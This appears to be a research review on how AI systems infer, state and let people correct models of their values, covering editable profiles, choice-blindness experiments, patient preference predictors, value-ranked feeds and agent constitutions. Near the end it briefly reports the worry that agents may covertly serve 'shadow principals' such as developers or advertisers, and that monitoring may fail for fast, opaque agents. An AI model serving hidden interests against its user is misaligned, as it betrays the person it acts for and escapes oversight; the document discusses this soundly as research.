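Writing out one's values takes effort, and inferring them from choices is ambiguous because different values can explain the same choices. A system can combine the two methods by inferring a model, putting it into words and letting the person correct it. A good correction should make the model more accurate and easier for the person to recognise as their own. In studies from 2026, however, people sometimes preferred a corrected model that predicted their choices no better than the uncorrected one.

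### Turning weights into sentences

When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most of us would guess that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order did not. A standard reward model makes no such guess. It describes each option with thousands of numbers and treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to narrow down the reasons:

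1. The software picks 100 pairs of options, such as films, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. The language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. It groups the reasons into themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions, with a description of each end. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
4. It judges many pairs of films on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these judgements into a score for every film.
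5. A text encoder has already turned each film's description into 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, a regression finds the weighted combination of these numbers that best reproduces the scores. This combination is the dimension's direction.

The software can then project any choice onto the dimensions, which means measuring how far apart the two options are in each direction. With ten dimensions, the chance that a person picks option B over option A is

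$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 d_1 + \theta_2 d_2 + \dots + \theta_{10} d_{10})}}$$

where *d*₁ is how much further B lies than A along the first dimension and *θ*₁ is the weight the person puts on it. The model now has ten weights to learn instead of 4,096, and each has a name.

The names also let people edit the model's inferences. Suppose Ana chooses *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, a spoof. The system picks the three dimensions on which the films differ most and suggests her preference on each, perhaps that she loves emotional depth and isn't into humour. Ana likes comedies, just not this one, so she keeps the first inference and removes the second. In another version of the interface, she would set each dimension to one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

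Averaging her responses gives a second set of weights, written *θ̄*. The system combines them with her choices by finding the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \theta_k^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_k (\theta_k - \bar\theta_k)^2$$

The first term is large when the weights predict her choices badly, and the second penalizes extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards her edits, and *μ* sets how strongly. If *μ* is zero, the system learns only from her choices.

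### More accurate, or just better liked?

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices about which action in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices about which film they would rather watch. About a third of each group only made choices, another third could also affirm or remove inferences, and the rest could choose a level. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for all 20.

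| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Named dimensions plus affirming or removing inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Named dimensions plus choosing a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The last two rows show what the edits added to the named dimensions. Every gain in the table is statistically significant, while the small loss could be due to chance.

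A harder test than comparison with random directions is comparison with the ten directions that capture the most variation between options, which have no names or obvious meaning. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy at this size. However, the named dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation between options. Participants also could not add their own dimensions, so if Ana refuses to watch films that show cruelty to animals, she cannot tell the system.

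Edits helped less as the system received data on more choices, so they should be most useful when an assistant has a new user.

Participants also compared profiles of themselves with and without their edits, and rated one prediction from each model. In every group they preferred the edited profile and the edited model's prediction, even the people who affirmed or removed inferences about films, whose edits had not made the model more accurate. The preference for the edited profile was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas.

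The gap between approval and accuracy is wider than the table suggests. The table's figures come from settings that the researchers chose afterwards because those settings predicted other participants well. The profiles people saw used settings that relied more heavily on the edits. With those settings, edits improved accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.5 points in the two groups of film-watchers, and both gains could be due to chance. Both groups still clearly preferred the edited profile.

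People may have preferred the edited profile because it repeated what they had just said. That can't easily explain why they also favoured the edited model's prediction about a new pair of films. But their ratings of the predictions are a weak test of accuracy, because each person rated only one per model, just after comparing the profiles.

### A portrait drawn from casual chats

People can also judge a model that an AI builds without asking them about their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot called Day, instructed to act like a curious friend. The average participant sent 159 messages over 24 days. A language model then used the chats to answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on each person's behalf. Participants also answered the questionnaire themselves, and in a two-hour interview they could read the AI's reason for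 each of its answers.

The AI's scores for the 19 values had a correlation of about 0.58 with people's own scores. On single items, 64% of its answers were within one point of the person's on the six-point scale, compared with the 44% expected if both had answered at random. Part of the correlation may reflect what people have in common. Most people rate caring above dominance, so an AI could achieve a positive correlation without learning anything about a particular person. Chance-corrected agreement (a version of kappa) ranged from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for freedom of thought.

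In a blind comparison of two charts, 15 participants said that the one based on their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. One of these five had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. These cases are evidence of the weaknesses of questionnaires as much as of the AI's insight.

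Participants also rated unlabelled answers that the AI had written in their name, for example about what the rich owe to society. Yun and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me).

| What the AI based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
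| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

People could generally tell an imitation of themselves from an imitation of their opposite. But answers based on random values still scored 51%, sometimes because they were pleasant or vague enough to suit anyone. Participants were also judging whether an answer sounded like them, so the ratings reflect tone as well as content.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. These are opinions about AI in general, so a participant could hold them even after finding several mistakes in their own profile.

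The interviews show why a person's agreement is hard to interpret. One man had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 on the grounds that he never thought about it, though the subject had not come up in the chats. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But when the AI cited another participant's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't value wealth, he called the connection "super forced".

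The kebab argument was obviously bad, so it was easy to reject. The argument about security was just as weak, since people rarely discuss national stability with a friend, but it sounded reasonable. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, add that several participants noticed themselves giving in to the AI's explanations as it happened. But the explanations can be right. One woman had rated caring for nature 5 and the AI gave it 2, which she thought was fair because she cares about nature but does little for it. An outsider can't tell from such a reaction whether the person has learned something or has been talked out of a value they hold.

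### Life goals from a week of screenshots

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, infer long-term goals from what people do on their computers. Goals are more specific than values, but inferring them raises a similar problem, because the same behaviour can serve different goals. Someone who prices flats in another city, looks up schools and messages a partner about them may want cheaper housing, a stable home for a growing family or a way out of a community where they no longer belong. More screenshots of their computer activity may not show which.

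Their system, Tempo, therefore starts by asking users 12 questions about their roles, routines and priorities, but not about their goals. A language model then describes what happens on screen and organizes the descriptions into four levels: single operations, short purposeful actions, recurring activities and, at the top, long-term goals. Users can trace a goal down to the screenshots behind it. They can rewrite or remove it, merge it with another, or move an activity to a different goal. All later inferences must be consistent with these edits.

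In Sapkota's own data, for example, Tempo had inferred a goal of becoming more visible in a research community, partly from messages about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper. Opening the activity showed where the mistake came from. Someone who saw only the final statement of the goal might have sensed that it was wrong without knowing why. When Sapkota removed the activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two goals into one.

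Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its inferences in a lab. They rated 80% of the goals positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for a stripped-down version that had neither the questions nor the four levels. But they rated 87% of the full system's goals positively for reflecting their priorities, compared with 73% for a version without the questions. The levels made the set of goals as a whole more representative.

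They also made the goals easier to check. When participants edited goals with all four levels visible, 93% rated the system's transparency positively, compared with 43% when they saw only goals and screenshots. The two views showed different goals, which may explain some of the difference. The study ended after one editing session, so it can't show whether edits improved later inferences.

Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted goals without checking the evidence because they found the goals validating. This problem matters for any editable value model. It resembles the Barnum effect, in which people take a vague personality description to be uniquely about them. Including some goals inferred for other participants would have been one way to measure the effect, but neither this study nor the one on values cards had such a comparison.

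The other problem is that people who spotted a wrong goal often couldn't supply the right one. One participant said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and asked for several alternatives to choose from. Offering alternatives would make editing easier, but the machine that got the goal wrong would then also write the correction.

Being watched also changed how some participants behaved. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp entirely, so Tempo may have learned how they wanted to live rather than how they normally do.

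### Defending an answer one never gave

The accuracy of people's corrections is limited by how well they know themselves, which psychologists have long questioned. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977 that people lack direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. More recent evidence comes from choice blindness, in which people seem not to notice when someone swaps their choice for another. In the first such experiment, from 2005, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected in only 13% of these cases, and in the rest they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

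In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off and revealed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

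Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69% let at least one stand. Independent raters, who did not know the participants' original ratings, read transcripts of what they said next and judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants corrected reversals more often when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale, but they still left 31% of those uncorrected. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely than the rest to correct the reversals.

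The altered answer can also become the person's real one. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people answered questions about political issues on a tablet, and the tablet moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected half of the altered answers. When they answered again a few minutes later and about a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was much larger among those who had also explained "their" position, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. A system that shows Ana a wrong inference and asks her to comment on it might therefore make the inference true.

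### Did they really not notice?

Some of these people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people, who chose between photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and theirs did so when the computer showed them the picture they had rejected, whether or not they said anything. After the experiment, participants identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time. The paper concludes that people detect the change but hesitate to report it, perhaps because they don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

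Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. They call this unconscious detection. They found no change in voting intentions, although an earlier Swedish study did, so the effects of false feedback vary. A wider pupil or lower confidence doesn't prove that someone consciously knew an answer had been altered.

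For a value model, it may not matter much which explanation is right, because a mistake that Ana notices but doesn't report stays in her profile. Whether she reports it may also depend on how competent the system seems. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter appeared less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). If this carries over to software, a polished assistant would receive fewer corrections than a clumsy one that made the same mistakes.

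There is also reason to expect people to notice errors in a profile more often than they notice a magic trick. Participants in the park had no reason to doubt that the marks on the page were their own, whereas Ana knows that a machine wrote her profile and that her job is to find its mistakes. No choice-blindness study in this group tested people under those conditions.

### Values that form when someone asks

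The experiments so far assume that people have a value and may misreport it. Many psychologists think that people construct at least some of their preferences when asked for them. Strandberg and colleagues describe evidence that small changes in context can alter political attitudes, but also a large study that found party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades.

False feedback has short-lived effects in some areas. According to Strandberg and colleagues, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that it changed people's preferences between faces, but the change was gone a week later. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least momentarily.

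Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an opinion someone can reverse within minutes isn't an opinion, because that would mean half of Swedes have no views on the most prominent moral issues in the news. They add that an attitude formed on the spot isn't necessarily less stable than a stored one.

A mixture seems most likely for someone like Ana. She may have cared about families all her life but never thought about how many years of life a dependent is worth until the analyst asked. In that case, she held the principle before the interview but formed the five-year rate during it. If the analyst had suggested eight years, she might have settled on a different number and approved it just as sincerely.

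### How much Ana's approval proves

Approval does rule out some errors. Participants in the chatbot study usually recognised an imitation of their opposite, so Ana would probably object to a profile that got most of her values backwards. To estimate roughly how well her approval protects against single mistakes, suppose that 20 of a profile's 100 lines are wrong. Ana approves all 80 correct lines and catches half of the wrong ones, about the rate at which people corrected reversed answers in the Swedish experiments. Her review is worth doing because it removes 10 errors, but 10 of the 90 lines she approves (11%) are still wrong. She would probably catch a smaller share of subtle errors, such as a rate of four years instead of five.

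A designer could measure how carefully Ana checks her profile by telling her that some lines are deliberately wrong and counting how many she finds. Telling her this also gives her permission to object, which might make her less reluctant to do so. The designer could mix in lines from other people's profiles to find out whether the profile is specific to her. The designer would still have to test the profile's predictions on choices that neither Ana nor the system has used, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

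Approval shows even less about what caused a choice. Ana may confirm that she chose patient B for the sake of B's family when in fact she was moved by a photograph in the file and came up with the reason afterwards.

Her word should count for more than her past choices, though, on the question of what ought to influence her. Suppose those choices show that photographs do influence her, and she deletes that line from the model because she thinks they shouldn't. The corrected model will predict her old choices less well, so her edit would count as a failure if judged only by predictive accuracy, but the model may be a better guide for an assistant that acts for her. Predictive accuracy is a poor test for a system that allocates kidneys on someone's behalf, though it is the right one for a service that recommends films.

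What Ana says about her values has this authority only if the system didn't talk her into it. Asking her again a week later doesn't settle that, because the false answers in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments still influenced people after a week. It is safer to ask her what she values before she sees the system's version, and to keep both, so that she can at least see whether she later changes her answer to match the system's.

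## Systems and documents that act on a person's stated values

When a person's own account of their values disagrees with a model learned from their choices, someone has to decide which to use. 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, let the people concerned decide. It matches surplus food from shops and canteens with food pantries, shelters and similar organisations, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, each dispatcher has to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients to design an algorithm that would suggest where each donation should go.

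### Two models of each person

Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of organisations. The questions gave facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The software then fitted a weight to each fact, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry but with normally distributed noise.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules by giving points to each fact. They tried the rules on a few pairs of organisations and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the software could update their learned models.

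Before choosing between the two models, participants answered 50 new questions. A researcher showed them both models, labelled only X and Y, as graphs and went through every question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. For each of these, the researcher worked out on paper how the two models scored the organisations, so participants could compare the models' decisions as well as their weights.

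Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The table shows how often each model matched three participants' new answers, and the average for the 14 people with both figures.

| Participant | Learned model | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the charity's staff | 92% | 68% |
| The director of a shelter and food pantry | 90% | 76% |
| A volunteer | 56% | 80% |
| Average of 14 people | 83% | 78% |

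This comparison favours the learned models because the new questions had the same form as their training questions. For many participants, the learned model was also the more recent of the two, and they chose it because it reflected their current thinking. Others liked its more gradual weights.

Four of the five people who preferred their own rules said the rules were better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what didn't. A learned model might, for example, give more and more weight to larger organisations when the person it modelled didn't think size should count that way. The fifth, the director in the table, kept his own rules although they matched fewer of his answers, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

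The method also influenced which values people expressed. One staff member focused on travel time when she compared organisations, because the questions reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She chose the learned model as the more realistic one, though she liked that writing rules pushed her beyond operational thinking. The learned model seems to describe how she works and the written rules how she would like to work, so it would need to be clear which one an assistant was following.

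Using both methods in turn helped another participant. She had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing her rules, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the next set of comparisons to check whether she could stick to that.

### What the charity uses now

Each person's model ranked all the organisations, and a weighted vote combined the rankings to recommend a recipient. *WeBuildAI* reports a simulation of this system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The researchers planned to try the system in the field next.

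The tool that 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers later adopted is simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes the feature, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee and a colleague. The software removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, placing those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while higher. The description mentions no models of individual people. According to the description, the ranking leaves out local food insecurity because the data don't cover every area that uses the platform.

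Dispatchers still make the decision. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that the quarter of sites with the fewest deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the feature launched. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because sites with unusually few deliveries in one period tend to have more in the next.

So the product seems not to use the personal models from the study. Neither account explains why, but a plausible reason is that building and comparing two models took about three hours of each person's time, while a single ranking for everybody takes none.

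### Advance directives

People were writing down their values for others to act on long before AI. In an advance directive, a person states what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. If that happens, relatives and doctors try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Most people never write a directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

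In a randomised trial, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether directives help relatives predict what a patient would want. The trial involved 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate they had chosen to decide for them, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. One group predicted without a directive. The others first read a directive the patient had completed, which either gave instructions for particular scenarios or described the patient's values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

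No version of the directive significantly improved surrogates' predictions for any illness or treatment. Among patients who had not written a directive before, discussion made patients and surrogates feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. Editing the film profiles had a similar effect, increasing people's satisfaction with the model without making it more accurate.

The surrogates already knew the patients well, so they may have learned little from the documents. An AI system that knows nothing about Ana could learn more from them, but it would also have to interpret them. If Ana writes that life is worth living as long as she can recognise her family, the reader still has to work out whether she would accept two weeks on a ventilator for a 30% chance of recovery.

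In *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that written instructions about treatment can't do what people expect of them. For a living will to work, a person has to write one, know what they would want, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach the people making the decision, and they have to understand and follow it. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work only 33% of the time.

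Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that patients instead name someone to decide for them. This person can respond to events that nobody foresaw, and some patients care more about who decides than about which treatment they get. But when the medically better option is unclear, relatives guess a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance, according to research reviewed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

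Later evidence suggests problems at several of these steps. *I Wish I Knew* reviews studies in which earlier conversations about end-of-life care did little to improve surrogates' accuracy and mainly made them less likely to say they didn't know. That may be worse than no effect, since a surrogate who admits not knowing is likely to look for other evidence. A study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* found that the orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences in only 30.2% of cases. In the other cases, the failure came after the patients had said what they wanted.

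Most people's preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but those of about 30% change in unexpected ways, according to a review discussed in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. A directive that was accurate when Ana signed it can therefore be wrong by the time a doctor reads it.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Relatives' poor record at predicting what patients want is one of the main arguments for using a computer instead. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and recording characteristics such as age, education and religion. When a patient can't communicate, a statistical model would then estimate what similar people tend to want. Critics replied that respecting a patient means basing decisions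 on the patient's own reasons, and that a correlation with age or religion isn't such a reason.

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised patient preference predictor to meet this objection. They propose fine-tuning a language model on text by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaire answers and the results of choice experiments. Developers could give the medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training. The model would predict which treatments the patient would want, how they would want the decision made, and how strong and certain these preferences are.

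Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model trained on S's own writing might predict that she would, even if a model of the population predicted that most young women like her would not.

Such a predictor would be personal but not explicit. S's husband could not read her values in it or find out which email had determined its prediction. Relying on it would also require assuming that what she wrote to friends reflected what she valued, and inferring values from any kind of behaviour has the same difficulty.

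Commentators cited in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggest using the predictor to fill in a draft directive while the person can still correct it. The result would be a readable document that the person has approved, which would be much easier to inspect than a hidden model. The person might still accept plausible mistakes, as people did with the profile built from their chats.

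The test published so far is of a less personal system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and others, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The podcast Code & Cure describes the task as predicting whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Average accuracy was 70.6%, which the developers judged equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Those estimates come from other studies, so this is weaker evidence than comparing the model with relatives on the same questions.

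Starke had doubted that a personalised predictor could work in the near future, and Earp and colleagues cite the result as encouraging. But we can learn little from it about their own proposal, because a survey of the population is very different from one patient's emails. Their prototype was still unfinished in April 2026.

Even a finished predictor would be hard to validate. If doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask them whether the prediction was right. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on healthy people, who can say what they would want in imagined situations, and comparing the predictions with those of relatives. Where possible, researchers would also study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide and again if they recover. The comparison with relatives would repeat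 Ditto's experiment with a computer's predictions added.

The wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues accept this problem and propose systematic tests of different wordings. A hospital could at least ask about S in many ways and treat the prediction as unreliable if the answer kept changing.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor isn't needed when there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, and can't help when there is none. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first assumes that people can use the evidence they have. In Ditto's trial, surrogates who had the patient's own directive in front of them predicted the patient's wishes no better than those who didn't. A machine could therefore still help if it read such evidence better than relatives do, though nobody has yet shown that one can.

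### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Social media users can immediately see what a system does with their values, unlike an unconscious patient. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people weight Schwartz's values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the software combines these ratings with the person's weights to order the feed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that such labels agree with the consensus of human annotators more often than individual annotators do.

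Suppose Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. With invented ratings between 0 and 1, a simple weighted sum orders four posts like this:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour organises meals for a sick family | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A runner boasts about a record time in a charity race | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Tomorrow's weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |
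| A former colleague announces a promotion | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |

The boastful runner comes second because the charity makes up for the boasting. If Ana never wants to see boasting, she needs a filter.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could use the controls to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. These feeds differed substantially from the ones platforms produce by predicting what users will click on or respond to. This is good evidence that a system can act on stated weights and that the effect is large enough to matter.

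Schwartz's list leaves out much of what people want from a feed. *Alexandria* (2025), by Kolluri and colleagues, offers 78 values collected from research on social media, such as well-being and productive discussion. Its browser extension reorders a user's feed on X, formerly Twitter, as they browse. After two studies with 12 and 257 people, Kolluri and colleagues concluded that users' needs vary enough to require a library this large. A longer list lets people say more precisely what they want, but it also gives them more to read.

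The weights in these systems describe the posts someone wants to see, which may not match the values they live by. Ana might want fewer posts about crime because she cares a great deal about her family's safety. If another assistant reused her feed settings as a general value profile, it would treat safety as a low priority for her.

### Personal constitutions for AI agents

An unwanted post wastes a few seconds of Ana's time, but an AI agent can spend her money or send messages in her name. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that checks an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. The user picks one or more written constitutions, such as a vegan one or one based on Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly the agent must follow each, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A separate overseer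 compares each planned action with the constitutions and can allow it, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user. A universal set of safety rules applies whatever the user chooses.

Level 5 works like the filter Ana needs for bribes. The lower levels are harder to interpret. Suppose someone planning a dinner sets the Jewish dietary constitution to 5 and the vegan one to 3. The agent finds a nearby kosher restaurant that serves a few dairy dishes, and a fully vegan kosher restaurant an hour away. The agent can't tell from a 3 whether avoiding dairy is worth an hour's drive, which is the usual problem with direct ratings of importance.

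Each setting also applies to a whole constitution. Watson and colleagues mention someone who dislikes aubergine but would eat it at a group meal, and someone who can't eat pork or shellfish for religious reasons. One person could easily fit both descriptions, and would then need two constitutions to keep the dislike separate from the prohibition.

Few users would write a constitution from scratch, so Watson and colleagues also built a prototype marketplace where people can publish their constitutions and adapt each other's. Adapting one saves a lot of time, but the person starts from somebody else's account of what being vegan or Jewish requires, and may never notice a clause they would have left out.

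The prototype works with outside models, including Anthropic's Claude. In tests, it reduced scores for harmful output by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused every harmful request in one standard set. Those benchmarks measure refusal to do harm, so they are evidence for the universal rules rather than the personal ones. To test the personal rules, researchers would have to ask vegans whether the agent's plans suited them, including in cases their constitution doesn't cover.

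### Memory and custom instructions

Most people who tell an AI system about themselves do so in an ordinary chat assistant. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write standing instructions and could draw on earlier conversations. ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that users could read and delete, but it could also use past chats without listing what it had taken from them. Claude kept a written summary that users could read and edit. Gemini let users save information about themselves. The companies revise these features often, so the details may have changed.

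These features store whatever the user or the assistant puts in them, and none was designed as a value model. The entries can differ widely in kind.

| Entry | What it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sits on a hospital committee. | A fact | What she cares about when she is there |
| Keep emails under 100 words. | An instruction | When a longer email would be better |
| Ana chose the flight with no changes. | A past choice | Whether she wanted comfort or a short journey |
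| I would rather lose work than miss my mother's appointments. | A statement of values | How much work, and which appointments |

Only the last entry states what the assistant should protect in a new situation. Ana can write such a statement in the instructions box, so these assistants can hold an explicit value model in plain text. But they don't ask her for one or separate it from her email preferences. If she leaves the box empty, the assistant has only facts and precedents, such as the refusal of a thesis extension after a family emergency.

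Editing an entry also may not change the assistant's advice. Ana can delete a sentence about her mother, but the assistant may still draw on the conversation it came from, or may never have used the sentence. To find out, she would have to ask for the same advice with and without the entry and compare the answers. Watson and colleagues' demonstration site lets users make this kind of comparison for a constitution, and it would be a useful feature in an ordinary assistant.

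## Arguments for and against making value models open to inspection and challenge

Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, uses "contestability" to mean people's capacity to challenge machine decisions and intervene in them. For a value model, this means that Ana can see what the model contains and change it, and that her change alters what the assistant does. If she deletes a sentence about her mother and the assistant gives the same advice as before, she has edited the model without contesting anything.

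According to research that Sapkota and colleagues review, most people who discover how a system represents them want to change that representation, and aren't satisfied with only accepting or rejecting the system's output. Mayer proposes that communities write value profiles and that each user decides which ones are active in which situation. Someone could use a profile about scientific discussion for a news feed and a family-friendly one for a group chat. Profiles can contain concrete rules, for example that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. If two active profiles conflict, the software would alert the user. The proposal has not been implemented, and Mayer accepts that managing many profiles could take a lot of mental effort.

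### Correcting errors and disowning impulses

The most practical argument for a readable model is that its owner can find the source of a mistake. Suppose the assistant recommends patient A over patient B, who has dependents, and Ana disagrees. She finds in her model that dependents count for three years instead of five. Changing the three to a five corrects this recommendation, and she can work out that it will also change every other case in which the patient without dependents would gain between three and five years more. With a hidden model, she can only mark this one recommendation as wrong, and the training process determines what else changes.

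The best reply is that people are poor at finding such mistakes, as the studies of user edits suggest. Several sets of principles can also fit the same choices, so a principle that looks right to Ana may not be the one that explains her behaviour. Developers of a hidden model can test it on thousands of cases, which may uncover more errors than Ana would find by reading an open one. But they still need Ana to say which recommendations get her values wrong.

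Another argument for readable models is that they can separate the values someone endorses from the impulses they would rather not act on. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be. A lapsed vegetarian asks this adviser whether to eat the meat dish that a generous host has offered. A system that only predicts choices would expect the user to eat it. The adviser compares its two models and gives the advice most likely to bring the user closer to the person they want to be. To do this, it needs information that distinguishes the two, which a list of past meals doesn't provide.

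However, what people endorse is sometimes worse than what they feel moved to do. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the slave hunters, although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it. An assistant that acted only on Huck's stated principles would have turned Jim in. This is a good objection to a model that contains only principles, but it is weaker against one that also records how Huck acts, because he could then see that his principles and actions conflict and think about which to trust.

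### Agents that bargain for someone

When an agent makes deals for Ana, other people also have to rely on what it agrees to. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has a "personal advocate", an AI agent that negotiates with other people's agents all day. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In one example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel lorries on their street. A lorry's agent either pays or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour gets through for free.

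In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make such bargains cheaper by lowering the costs of finding out what people want and of enforcing contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are hard to compare, and leave open whether people would be better off overall.

Krier describes the advocate as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's interest. It is hard to know whether the advocate fulfils this duty. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. Employers and clients usually deal with this problem by monitoring the people who act for them, but Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring might not work for AI agents that act very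 fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

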